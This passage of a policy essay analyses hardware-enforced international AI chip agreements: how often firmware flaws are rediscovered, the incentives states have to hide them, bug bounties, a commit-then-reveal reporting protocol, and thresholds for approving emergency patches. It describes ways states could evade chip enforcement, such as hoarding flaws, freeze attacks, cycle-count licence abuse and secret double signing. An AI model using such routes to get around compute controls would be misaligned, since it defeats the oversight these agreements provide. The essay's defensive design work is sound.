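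Ablon and Bogart's point about plentiful flaws also applies less well to a short program. Disclosing one flaw in Windows may achieve little because there are many others. A few thousand lines of audited code may contain only a handful, so each disclosure removes a substantial share of those left. A low rediscovery rate would then be a reason to report a flaw, because the next audit is unlikely to catch it.

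Routine code changes also shorten a flaw's life. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because the vendor had changed the code, and less often because someone else had found the flaw. RAND found that minor updates come every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Firmware that expires after a month would have an update interval closer to that of phones, and the approvers could deliberately rewrite sensitive parts at each renewal. But every rewrite can add new mistakes, and engineers would have to repeat any formal proof.

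### What each state expects the others to do

The analysis so far has treated the rival as a fixed risk, but the rival also chooses whether to hide or report the flaws it finds. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010) and Bao and colleagues (2017) modeled this choice as a game between states. A very small version of this game shows the difficulty.

Suppose two states are equally likely to find a particular flaw in a year. If only one finds it and hides it, that state gains 1 and the other loses 2. If both find and hide it, each loses 2. If either reports it, the approvers patch it and neither state gains or loses. With a 20 per cent chance each, there is a 16 per cent chance that only the first state finds the flaw, the same chance that only the second does, and a 4 per cent chance that both do. The table gives the first state's average result.

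| First state's policy | Rival reports | Rival hides |
|---|---|---|
| Report, 20% chance each | 0 | −0.32 |
| Hide, 20% chance each | +0.16 | −0.24 |
| Report, 90% chance each | 0 | −0.18 |
| Hide, 90% chance each | +0.09 | −1.71 |

At 20 per cent, hiding is better for each state whatever its rival does. Both therefore hide and lose 0.24 each on average, whereas if both had reported, neither would have lost anything. This prisoner's dilemma is the strongest case for a treaty duty to report, because neither state can reach the better result alone.

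If the chance of rediscovery is 90 per cent, a state does far better to report a flaw when it expects its rival to hide what it finds. But hiding still gains a little against a rival that always reports, because that rival will not use the flaw. Frequent rediscovery makes it disastrous for both states to hide flaws, but reporting is the best policy for both only if hiding also carries some penalty.

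The more likely a rival is to rediscover a hidden flaw, the smaller the penalty needed to deter hiding it. Suppose a hidden flaw comes to light when the honest rival reports the same one, and investigators then search the records and catch the hoarder one time in ten. The penalty would have to be 40 times the gain at a 20 per cent chance of rediscovery, but only 1.1 times the gain at 90 per cent. A duty to disclose that looked unenforceable in 2017 could become workable if AI searchers make it likely that someone else will soon report the same flaw.

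### Whether the whole agreement survives a hidden flaw

A state might hide a flaw for years without using it. Aarne and Petrie model a member's later choice between keeping to an AI agreement and secretly breaking it. In their model, if one of two blocs breaks the agreement and the other detects it, the second abandons the limits too and they race.

Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Three other quantities matter: the value of winning the race, *V*; the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both, *c*; and the chance that the bloc that cheats first wins, *w*. They count losing the race and a catastrophe both as zero. Neither bloc gains on average by cheating as long as

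*V* × (1 − *c*) × *w* < 1.

Their example sets *V* at 1.5, assuming that states value extra power but value keeping what they have more. It sets *c* at 0.1, based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With these values the agreement holds while *w* is below 0.74, so a state would need odds of about three to one in its favour to gain by cheating. If *V* is 2, the limit drops to 0.56. If *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*V*, which is one third when *V* is 1.5, a state never gains by cheating, however good its odds.

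Aarne and Petrie expect *w* to stay fairly close to 0.5 in an agreement that relies on monitoring alone, because the other bloc can respond as soon as it detects cheating. They expect *w* to be higher where the chips themselves enforce the limits, because the other bloc's chips stay restricted. A firmware flaw that freed a whole fleet of chips at once could raise *w* a great deal.

They do not estimate how far a flaw would raise *w*, and their model leaves out rediscovery, but both are easy to add. Suppose an exclusive flaw gives the cheat a 0.9 chance of winning. The product is then 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.2, and cheating is worthwhile. If the rival has secretly found the same flaw, it can break out on the same day and *w* goes back to 0.5. Now suppose a state has hidden a flaw for five years. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, there is a 25 per cent chance that the rival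 has it too, the product is 1.08, and cheating is still slightly worthwhile. At 20 per cent a year, that chance is 67 per cent, the product is 0.85, and cheating is not worthwhile. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance that the rival has the flaw reaches about 40 per cent.

Frequent rediscovery somewhat strengthens the case for disclosure, because it makes a hidden flaw less useful to an attacker as well. But an agreement restrains neither bloc if both probably know the same way to evade it. Each bloc also knows that the other may be making the same calculation with a different estimate of how often flaws are rediscovered.

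Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is crude in other ways. Most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, so a race is less bad for the loser than the model assumes and cheating is somewhat more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. Real violations also vary in severity, from refusing an inspection to running a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie count privately researching ways around the hardware as a mild violation, so a government that finds a flaw and keeps it secret has already committed one.

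## Whether bug bounties can bring hidden flaws out

A state that hides a flaw can no longer use it once someone else reports it and engineers patch it. A bug bounty, a public offer to pay for reports of flaws, could get the flaw patched sooner, either by tempting that state to sell it or by paying other people to find it. States are unlikely to sell, so most of a bounty's value would come from the other searchers.

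### How a bounty works

Hack the Pentagon, the American government's first bounty, ran in April and May 2016 and followed the typical steps. The organiser begins by setting the scope, meaning the systems people may attack and the methods they may use. The Pentagon offered only its public-facing systems and required background checks. The organiser also grants safe harbour, a promise not to prosecute or sue anyone who keeps to the rules. Adam Segal points out in *Using Incentives to Shape the Zero-Day Market* that finding a flaw often means going beyond the access the owner has authorised, which is a crime under American law.

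Staff then triage the reports by trying to reproduce each flaw, discarding mistaken or harmless reports, and ranking the rest by severity. If several people report the same flaw, the organiser usually pays only the first. The payment amount normally depends on the flaw's severity.

According to a Department of Defense account, 1,410 people signed up for Hack the Pentagon, and the first report arrived within 13 minutes. Triage reduced the 1,189 reports to 138 valid, distinct flaws. Earlier professional tests had missed all of them, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. The programme cost $150,000, about half of it in bounties, and the Pentagon estimated that a hired firm would have charged more than $1 million for a similar audit.

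The Pentagon paid HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, to handle the bug reports. This reassured hackers who feared that the government would build a database of hackers from their personal details. A bounty run by several governments would have to reassure hackers about each of them.

A bounty also depends on whoever pays for it. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Annual Report 2025* says that Hack the Pentagon moved to a new host after the Pentagon dissolved the office that ran it, and that the new host has requested funding in the fiscal 2028 budget. The permanent reporting programme that grew out of the first bounty has logged 58,436 flaws since its launch.

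### Paying states and paying outsiders

A member that plans to break an AI agreement would be unlikely to reveal the flaw that lets it do so for a few million dollars. Segal notes that political espionage and disruption may have no economic value to weigh against a bounty. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that wanted the American government to buy flaws and disclose them, conceded that paying well would not stop hostile states from developing their own.

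Money has more influence on the people who sell flaws to states than on the states themselves. In 2016 the FBI reportedly paid more than $1.3 million for a flaw that let it unlock one iPhone. A researcher who found a flaw in the guarantee processor could offer it to an intelligence agency or to the joint body, and a high bounty would persuade some researchers to choose the joint body. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic model of bounties, treats participants as potential enemies of the organiser because they may profit from a flaw in some other way if the reward is too low.

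The stronger effect is on flaws that a state already holds. At RAND's median rate of exposure, a hidden flaw has a 75 per cent chance of lasting five years. If a bounty attracted enough searchers to add a separate chance of exposure each year, say an illustrative 20 per cent, that would fall to 24 per cent. Any bounty report also hurts the hoarding state more than a rival's secret discovery would, because it ends in a patch.

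A report from an outsider also gives investigators a reason to search old records for signs that a member had been using the flaw. The more likely such a report is, the smaller the penalty needed to deter hoarding, as with rediscovery by an honest rival.

Bounties work less well on well-tested code, because attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws there. The low rediscovery rate for hardened code comes from a 2015 simulation in Moussouris and Siegel's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which Facebook funded. Katie Moussouris was then policy chief at HackerOne, which had an obvious interest in bounties, but HackerOne's summary of the model concluded that rewarding better search tools would shrink an attacker's stockpile more efficiently than buying single flaws. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* explains that the best attackers find flaws by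 skill and defenders can't hire enough people like them, but tools help everyone else catch up.

AI models can now search for hidden flaws, so the joint body should run its own AI search first and use the bounty to pay for any flaws it misses.

### Geer's plan to buy every flaw

The most ambitious proposal came from Dan Geer, the security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves American intelligence agencies. In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014), a speech in which he spoke only for himself, he proposed that the United States publicly offer ten times any competing bid, buy every flaw on the market, and publish them all. He repeated the passage that October in a mailing-list post, *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*.

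Geer expected the high prices to draw more people into searching for flaws, and publication to make every purchased flaw worthless as a weapon. A government that owned a nearly complete list of the world's flaws would not need to know which ones its adversaries had collected. Some sellers would refuse to deal with Americans, but he thought they would have to sell quickly, because their flaw would lose its value as soon as someone else found it and sold it to Washington.

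The plan depends on flaws being scarce. Fixing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but if there are 6,000 it makes no detectable difference, and the government would only raise costs for taxpayers and software companies. Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough, but added that colleagues were seeing web applications so large that only machines could have written them, and that machine-made flaws might change his analysis in a direction he couldn't predict. Three years later, *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quoted RAND's finding that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, which is hard to reconcile with scarcity.

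Dorothy Denning, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, thought the cost manageable but opposed the plan. Denning (2015) estimated that buying the roughly 8,000 flaws added to an official database in 2014 would cost $8 million at an average price of $1,000 each, or $800 million at $100,000 each. She worried more about the incentives. A company's developer could plant a bug and have an accomplice collect the reward, and software companies would have less reason to write careful code if the government paid for their mistakes. She also doubted that the government would publish everything it bought, and cited a Symantec study in which attacks using particular flaws rose as much as 100,000-fold after disclosure. Segal also objected that large payouts would draw a limited pool of researchers into hunting for bugs in finished products instead of preventing them.

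Most of these objections are weaker for one short program with few flaws left in it. The total cost would also be small. Five purchases a year at $13 million each, ten times the FBI's reported price, would cost $65 million. If a company wrote the code under contract, members could make the company pay part of each award, which would restore the incentive that Denning feared losing.

Planted bugs are a greater danger here, because a $13 million prize would tempt an engineer on the project far more than an ordinary bounty does. The joint body should bar everyone who worked on the code from collecting bounties, and hold back part of each award until it has traced who wrote and who reviewed the faulty lines. Denning's point about publication also matters more here, since any chip owner could use a published flaw against the agreement. The joint body would have to publish each flaw together with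 its patch, which is later than Geer wanted.

### What the Swiss voting tests found

Switzerland's online voting system is a useful comparison because its designers had to assume that the people running it might cheat. The servers that shuffle the encrypted votes to hide who cast each one must also produce a mathematical proof that nobody added, dropped or changed any.

The state-owned Swiss Post let the public attack its online voting system from 25 February to 24 March 2019. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 'minor' vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* reports that 3,186 people registered but only 80 submitted findings, although changing votes undetected could earn up to 50,000 Swiss francs. The authorities confirmed 16 of the 173 reports, all in the lowest category.

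During the same weeks, researchers who read the source code found that the proof was unsound, so whoever controlled a shuffling server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Two other teams independently reported the same flaw while the first team was discussing it with Swiss Post. Swiss Post eventually listed three critical findings among 84 reports on the source code, and did not offer online voting in the May 2019 ballot.

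The people who attacked the running system had found nothing similar. A bounty for enforcement software might miss such flaws too if it offered only finished chips, so its scope should include the code, the specification and any formal proofs. Openness also helped people elsewhere. The electoral commission of New South Wales, in Australia, had bought its voting system from the same supplier and admitted during a state election that the shuffling flaw affected that system. When researchers announced another flaw 12 days later, the commission said its system was safe, but outsiders could not check this because the code was secret.

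Swiss Post now runs a permanent bounty with rewards of up to €230,000 and repeats the public attack each year. According to *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026), it received 85 reports in July 2026, confirmed six and paid about 38,000 francs. The most serious finding could have interrupted the voting server but could not have changed a vote. Swiss Post also gave 20 selected testers deeper access than the public. The result is encouraging, but the 2019 test of the running system also ended without a critical finding.

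### Putting real devices in researchers' hands

Apple opened a closer equivalent to enforcement software to outside researchers in October 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests from its phones, and a phone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has made public. Apple offered up to $1 million for the worst class of flaw and released tools that let researchers run the server software on their own Macs. Researchers can use these tools to look for mistakes in the code, but they can't use them to find out whether someone tampered with a server's chips in the factory.

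Aarne and Petrie propose giving security researchers randomly selected flexHEG devices so they can try known and new attacks on them. Random selection would prevent a manufacturer from picking clean samples. It would also make the researchers' tests a second inspection, separate from the official sampling of finished chips.

Giving out samples would reveal few secrets, because any member's agencies already own thousands of these chips and can take apart as many as they like. The programme would mainly help people who are not working for a state. Samples need to carry test keys that real data centres reject, or they would become a supply of uncounted AI chips. Because tampering destroys a device's keys, researchers studying the enclosure would use up samples quickly, so the joint body could give them enclosures and guarantee processors without the expensive AI chip.

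### The flood of AI-written reports

In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free tool that many programs use to transfer data, closed a bug bounty they had run since April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg* that the flood of worthless AI-generated reports took "a serious mental toll" and that refuting them took a long time. According to LWN, he had first required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped only a little.

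Stenberg told a Swedish news site, quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. The money was attracting the bad ones, and according to TechRadar, curl has accepted reports without paying for them since February.

Larger programmes have trouble keeping up even with valid reports. In TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings*, the chief executive of HackerOne writes that its customers now fix a critical flaw in about half the time it took a year ago, yet their backlog of unfixed critical flaws has grown nearly 29-fold. He says a report that takes seconds to generate can take up hours of an analyst's time. His company sells the remedy he recommends, but curl's experience supports his account of the problem. Low acceptance rates do not prove that AI is the cause, though. Swiss Post rejected 84 of 103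 reports in the third quarter of 2025 without blaming AI, and in 2019 it confirmed only about one in eleven.

Triage is easier for enforcement software because a machine can do most of it. The agreed rules define what a flaw is, so the joint body could require each finder to submit a program that makes a test device break a named rule. If the program fails, the system would reject the report before anybody reads it. A small deposit, returned for any serious attempt, would discourage bulk submissions. People would still need to judge reports of physical attacks or of mistakes in the rules themselves, and these reports could go into a separate queue with a higher deposit.

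### A joint bounty for enforcement software

The Swiss tests also offer a model for funding. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, the federal government and the cantons, which run elections, together contributed 250,000 francs, and a committee with members from both supervised the test. When Geer circulated his speech, Thomas Lim of the security company Coseinc replied in *Black Hat keynote* (2014) by asking why only the American government should buy flaws. Under an AI agreement, all members could buy them together by paying their shares several years ahead into a common fund, which would pay out automatically once a test device had confirmed a flaw. No member could then withhold money from the programme or veto an award that embarrassed it.

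Safe harbour is harder to arrange between states because every member would have to change its law to protect finders, including those who report a flaw abroad. China bans sending unpublished details abroad to anyone but the product's maker, so the joint body would have to count as the maker. It would then have to report each flaw to the Chinese ministry within two days, and China would learn of it before the other members. The agreement would need to exempt the joint body from that duty.

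Members would also have to decide whether government employees may collect bounties, a question the Pentagon's lawyers had to settle for their own staff in 2016. Paying government employees could bring out flaws that agencies are hiding, since an official who knew of one could report it anonymously. But governments would see this as an invitation to betray secrets, and many would probably refuse to join on those terms. The fund might achieve much the same result with less offence if it never asked finders who they are, beyond checking that they didn't write the code. It would be awkward to enforce this exclusion without learning names.

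The states would still have to decide who sees a report first. A company like HackerOne, which is subject to one member's law, would be a poor choice, as would any national agency. Whoever read the reports first could exploit a flaw before the other members knew of it, or hide it by declaring the report worthless.

### Committing first and opening together

A commit-then-reveal protocol removes most of that power. It builds on the hash that a member would send under a treaty duty to disclose, but outside finders need more protection because no government backs them. Suppose there are five members.

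1. The finder writes a report containing the demonstration program and a payment address, and adds a long random number.
2. The finder computes a hash of the whole file and posts it in a public log, which records the time.
3. At the same moment the finder submits the file itself, encrypted so that it opens only when three of the five members each supply their part of the key.
4. Engineers whom all the members have appointed open the file together on an isolated computer, recompute the hash and compare it with the log.
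5. A test device runs the demonstration. If it breaks a rule, the fund pays the address in the file and the engineers begin a patch.
6. The members' governments receive the full report with the patch, or after 14 days if there is none yet.

The random number stops people from guessing the report behind a hash. If reports followed a standard form that named one of 5,000 lines of code and one of 50 types of mistake, there would be only 250,000 possible reports, and without the random number a laptop could hash them all in about a second to see which one matched. The payment address stops people from stealing the bounty by copying the hash into the log under another name, because the file behind the hash directs payment only to the original finder.

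The finder has to submit the encrypted file along with the hash. If only the hash were required, a state could log a flaw the day it found it, use it for years, and reveal the file only when somebody else reported the same flaw, claiming to have found it first. Under this protocol, the engineers can open the file whether or not the finder cooperates.

Opening a report takes three parts of the key, so no two members can read it early or prevent it from being opened. If three members refuse, the finder may publish the file after 14 days and the fund must still pay, which gives every member a reason to open it. The engineers also cannot suppress a report by calling it harmless, because once the file is out, anyone can check it against the hash and run the demonstration again.

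The log would also help answer Geer's question about scarcity. Suppose the joint body's own AI search finds ten flaws in a release and outsiders find eight, with four on both lists. If the two searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, the release has about 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20, flaws. The searchers have found 14, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, since easy flaws tend to appear on both lists and hard ones on neither. Under an ordinary bounty, late finders have no reason to report, so the overlap goes unrecorded. Dividing a small fixed sum among everyone who reports the same flaw before the patch would bring in those reports, and a finder would gain little by having friends report it too.

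### Risks that remain

No protocol can make people submit the flaws they find, or stop them from also selling them to someone else. A hash shows that somebody had the report by a certain date, but that person may already have sold it to an intelligence agency. The Swiss Federal Chancellery considered this and judged it harmless as long as the organisers also hear of the weakness and fix it. That is reasonable for an election some months away, but a state that bought a way to copy model weights might need only a day to copy them.

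The appointed engineers could also leak. Splitting the key among them prevents any one of them from reading a report alone, but once the report is opened, every bloc has someone who knows the method, and a government may be able to pressure its own citizen on the team.

The log could even provoke a state to use a flaw it is hoarding. When a new hash appears, the state can't tell whether it covers the same flaw, so it may use the exploit while it still works. The joint body could reduce this danger by publishing one combined hash every day, even when no reports have arrived, and giving each finder a receipt that proves their report is included. Finders would then have to trust the body for up to a day, until the next hash is published.

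After the engineers open a genuine report, the flaw can still be exploited until k approvers have signed a patch and operators have installed it. If that takes months, the fund will have paid for a flaw that several governments may know about but none can yet fix.

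## Who should have to approve an emergency patch

A faster process for approving repairs could also be used to approve sabotage faster, because the chip checks only how many signatures a patch has, not what the patch does. Anyone who can approve an emergency patch can therefore also change the rules the software enforces.

There are three main ways to handle approval of emergency patches. Every approver could have to sign every patch, however urgent. A small emergency council could patch first and ask the members to ratify its decision later. Or the members could limit emergency powers to pausing chips and tightening rules, so that nobody could loosen a rule in a hurry. No government has tried any of these on AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has built a prototype of a licence that needs several governments' approval, and its list of open questions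 includes what should happen when a government does not respond.

### Every approver signs every patch

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, an update takes effect only if every approver has signed it. The approvers are a small set of major states or blocs, whose public keys go into each guarantee processor during assembly.

A veto arguably matters most in an emergency. Reviewers have hours instead of weeks, nobody wants to be blamed for a delay, and a state that hoped to insert a backdoor into the firmware would choose that moment. A veto also makes it easier for powerful states to join. Without one, Aarne and Petrie warn, the other members could throttle a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, or press that state to share its technology.

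One argument for a veto that can stop everything is that if AI development could affect the survival of humanity, perhaps it should continue only with the consent of every major power. This argument is easier to accept if the veto covers only the chips used for research and development, while the chips that run finished models in critical systems follow a fixed set of rules.

Unanimity has drawbacks even when everyone acts in good faith. Each extra approver adds protection against abuse but slows decisions, and the approver least worried about a risk decides whether the members act on it. Smaller states also want a say, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them could act as one approver. The group would then have to agree internally before signing.

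If there are only two approvers, requiring both signatures lets either one block a repair, while requiring only one lets either rewrite the other's firmware. Adding a neutral third approver and requiring two of the three signatures would end the deadlock, but the third approver would decide whenever the other two disagreed.

### A council that patches first

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft AI treaty with the closest published rule for acting first and getting approval later. The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, could immediately change the limits on training computation, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive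 Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

If every state must approve an emergency patch, whoever is using the flaw can keep using it while the states discuss the patch. A council can act sooner, and a later vote keeps it accountable. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) found that on blockchains, ledgers that many parties run jointly, councils typically contained an attack in 60 to 90 minutes, while full votes took days to weeks. The comparison covers only nine council cases and five votes.

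The treaty draft, however, covers numbers and definitions, which are easier to undo than firmware. If nobody ratifies a new limit, the old one applies again on day 31, but rollback protection prevents a simple return to the old firmware if nobody ratifies a patch. The chips could lock down, which would punish every owner for a dispute between governments. Or the approvers could sign the old code again, which would bring back the flaw and give a member that was exploiting it a good reason to refuse ratification.

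It would be safer for an emergency patch to stay in force until the approvers sign a replacement. But a deadlock among the members would then keep the council's patch in place indefinitely, so the council would need another reason to be careful. It could lose the power to issue further patches until the members had voted on the last one. Failing to win approval would then penalize the council without stopping the chips.

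Later review also can't undo some harms. A bad patch that let a forbidden training run continue for a week would leave evidence, and the members could demand compensation. But if a bad patch exposed the keys that protect a model's weights, a thief could copy the weights within a day. So the members could let the council patch the code that limits computation, but require full approval for any change to the code that guards weights.

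Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different types of update, which would allow this kind of division. Changing a whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might take fewer signatures. The device could also keep the list of approvers in a part of memory that emergency patches cannot alter. This would stop the council from making itself permanent, but a council patch could still let every workload through until somebody replaced the patch.

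Designers of other shared systems have not settled these questions either. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research programme for a blockchain's voting system, still lists as open problems how to limit, time and revoke an emergency committee's powers, and how to ratify or reverse its actions.

### Powers that can only pause or tighten

The members could order a pause on the day they learn of a flaw, because they don't need to have a repair ready. A pause also can't exempt anyone's chips from the rules, and if it is misused, the victims lose working time but not their secrets. The idea comes mainly from blockchain programs. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) describes a lending system called Compound, where a group of four to six people can pause four named functions.

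A device can easily enforce a tighten-only rule for numerical limits. If the ceiling on training computation is 10²⁵ FLOP, the firmware could accept a lower ceiling with three signatures and a higher one only if every signatory signs.

Code is harder to judge, because no simple test shows whether a new program is stricter than an old one. Engineers could avoid the comparison by adding the emergency patch as a second check beside the existing firmware, so that a workload runs only if both checks allow it. Even a badly written second check could then only add refusals. This would require a kernel such as seL4 to keep the two programs apart. The second check would not stop an exploit that took control of the guarantee processor before either check ran.

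This position has three serious weaknesses for AI chips. A pause cannot quickly stop an unwilling owner's chips, because the only reliable way to switch them off remotely is to let their licences expire. It may not affect the chips that matter most, since a state that can already evade the rules can probably ignore the pause while every honest member obeys it. Some emergencies also require loosening the rules. If a faulty clock check began locking down compliant chips, a council that could only tighten the rules could not help.

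One kind of tightening avoids the first two weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie note that devices holding advanced models could refuse to share them with any device that can't prove it runs a recent enough version. The honest members' machines would carry out this quarantine immediately, without the suspected cheat's cooperation. The quarantine would fail only if the flaw also let the cheat forge that proof.

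### The arithmetic of signatures

Suppose seven approvers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being available to sign in time. The chance that all seven sign is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. If five signatures are enough, the chance is 97 per cent.

| Signatures required from seven | Chance of enough in time | Refusals that block a patch | Approvers who could pass a harmful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
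| 7 | 48% | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 85% | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 97% | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 4 | 4 |

Most of the gain in speed comes from lowering the requirement from seven signatures to six. Below five, each further reduction adds little speed and makes it easier for a group of allies to push through firmware that harms the other states.

The real chances would be lower, because emergencies tend to disrupt several governments at once. If one crisis in ten put three of the seven out of contact together, five signatures would be impossible in those cases, and the overall chance of getting them could not exceed 90 per cent, however reliable the approvers were otherwise. Even when an official can be reached, somebody still has to read the patch before the official signs.

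*Privocracy* (2026) describes a system in which a group votes privately to authorise operations. In urgent cases, the system saves time by counting the votes once a set share of them has arrived, instead of waiting for everyone. The firmware check that Petrie and Aarne describe already stops counting when it reaches k signatures, so the members could save more time only by lowering k or by preparing the approvers better, for example by keeping staff on duty around the clock.

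The number of deliberate refusals needed to block an update follows a different formula, n − k + 1, where n is the number of voters and k is the number of votes required. If an update needs seven votes out of ten, three refusals leave seven willing voters and the update can still pass, but four refusals leave only six and block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, or three in this case, which is one too few.

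In an emergency, however, three voters who refuse to sign can delay about half of all urgent patches, even though they are one vote short of a veto. If all ten voters are willing and each has a 90 per cent chance of being available, at least seven sign in time in 99 per cent of cases. If three refuse, the patch needs all of the other seven, and the chance drops to 48 per cent. The three can also describe their refusals as caution.

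Aarne and Petrie suggest that some states could have more votes than others, and that even a large multinational company might bargain for one. If approval takes seven votes out of ten, a state needs four to block a patch alone, so at most two states can have a veto. Raising the requirement to eight would let three states hold three votes and a veto each. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to negotiate for a veto, because the others could otherwise combine against them. But states that fear one country becoming too powerful might want a supermajority to be able to overrule it, and could accept the risk of being overruled themselves if none could predict which country that would be.

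### An approver that can already evade the rules

The greatest danger of a veto is that the state holding it may no longer need the system to work. A state that has secretly freed its own chips from enforcement can refuse to sign a routine update, give a plausible technical reason, and ask for almost anything in return for its signature once the other states' firmware expires. If a majority can extend the current version, as Aarne and Petrie propose, that state loses its leverage but keeps its lead.

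If somebody reports the flaw, the cheating state can refuse to sign the repair and the others can extend the flawed version, but every government now has the details and can free its own chips from the limits. The cheating state's advantage lasts only until its rivals have built exploits. By then the limits depend on each government keeping its word, and the agreement has lost the enforcement that justified it.

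Refusing to sign a repair attracts suspicion but doesn't prove cheating, because an honest approver may fear that the patch contains a backdoor or an unrelated change to the rules. The members could make the motive clearer by banning rule changes from emergency patches and giving any approver that objects 48 hours to name the lines of code it distrusts. An approver that named none, or that also rejected a corrected version, would have to accept extra inspections. The members would also be wise to require fewer signatures for a repair than for a new rule, so that no single approver could block a repair.

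The number of signatures needed for an extension also involves a trade-off. If one is enough, no approver can threaten the others with a lockdown, but any approver can keep an old version running for its own chips. If all must sign, no approver can do that secretly, but any of them can lock everyone down by refusing. With n approvers and e signatures needed, it takes n − e + 1 refusals to force a lockdown and e signatures to keep an old version running. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With five approvers, a majority rule sets both at three.

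Majority approval protects less well against holdouts in a very small group. Aarne and Petrie point out that two of three approvers can still refuse together and make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this leverage as a way to make powerful states share the benefits of AI or accept stricter safety rules. That argument is hard to apply to repairs, because the leverage would go to whoever the open flaw harmed least.

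Licences raise the same issue. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence signed by any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. This would protect well against political shutdowns. But if licences are also used to make owners install patches, each of those states could keep licensing its own chips to run the flawed version.

### Old versions that stay in use

A signed patch closes a flaw only once the chips are running it. Suppose a chip receives a 90-day licence on 1 March and a member reports a flaw later that day. The approvers sign the patch on 15 March, and licences issued from then on require the new version. The chip's existing licence does not, so its owner can exploit the flaw until 30 May, 90 days after the report. An owner who renewed on 14 March could exploit it until 12 June, 103 days after the report.

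The members could remove the extra 13 days by issuing only seven-day licences from the moment they confirm a report. To shorten the rest of the delay, they would have to use shorter licences all the time. With seven-day licences, an owner could delay a patch by a week at most, but each chip would need 52 renewals a year instead of about four. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through data diodes, which pass information in only one direction, so a secret data centre could receive them without sending anything out. Frequent renewal also gives more power to anyone who can block it, because a refusal would stop the other members' chips within a week instead of three months.

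The type of clock matters too, because a guarantee processor can measure a licence either with a real-time clock or by counting the chip's own cycles, which stop when the chip is off. Petrie and Aarne warn that cycle counting could let an owner save up usage time. A state could store several thousand chips with valid licences for a flawed version and still exploit the flaw in 2033, even if everyone else had fixed it in 2030. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports, but a real-time clock would solve the problem more directly.

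Makers of ordinary software already use expiry dates for a related reason. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps sending a user an outdated version with known flaws instead of the security update. The Update Framework, a general system for distributing software safely, counters this by putting an expiry time on all its signed information, according to *ASSURED* (2018). The user in a freeze attack wants the new version, but the owner of an AI chip may prefer the old one, so the device has to enforce the expiry date against its owner.

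Aarne and Petrie describe a state that waits to install an update until the others have done so. Rollback protection stops the others from going back, so for a while only the waiting state can break the new rules. If every state expects this, each will want to install last. Making all licences expire on the same date would reduce the problem, since no state could gain more than the others by waiting, but one failure in the licensing system could then stop every chip at once.

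Secret double signing is harder to detect. All the approvers publicly sign a stricter version, and then a few secretly sign an extension of the old one for use in some of their data centres. The chips there receive a valid extension and cannot detect that a newer version exists. If an extension required more signatures, more states would have to take part in the plot. Remote attestation would expose the plot only on chips that report their version.

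Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to future research. The signing device would run software similar to that on the chips it controls, so a state that knew of a flaw in that software might be able to make the device sign conflicting updates. A public log would be a separate safeguard. If chips accepted only extensions that came with proof of an entry in the log, an approver would have to publish an extension to use it. Several members would need to compare their copies of the log, in case its operator showed different versions to different people.

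### The fallback version and rules about future rules

Refusing to sign does less damage if an expired chip keeps running under a restricted set of rules. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It might always allow any computation on a small group of chips with slow connections to the outside, as well as work that the authorities have once approved, such as running a model they have found safe. If the baseline covered most ordinary uses, the members might not need extensions, and a state that disliked a majority's new rules could use the baseline instead. Major states would still object to losing the ability to develop advanced models.

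A flaw in the baseline, however, could undermine every later patch. Suppose the baseline measures the size of a group of chips incorrectly, so that 10,000 connected chips can pass as many small groups. The members can fix the same mistake in the main firmware, but they need the users' consent to fix it in the baseline. An owner could then use the flaw just by letting the main firmware expire. Rollback protection doesn't prevent this, because the chip is supposed to enter the baseline on expiry.

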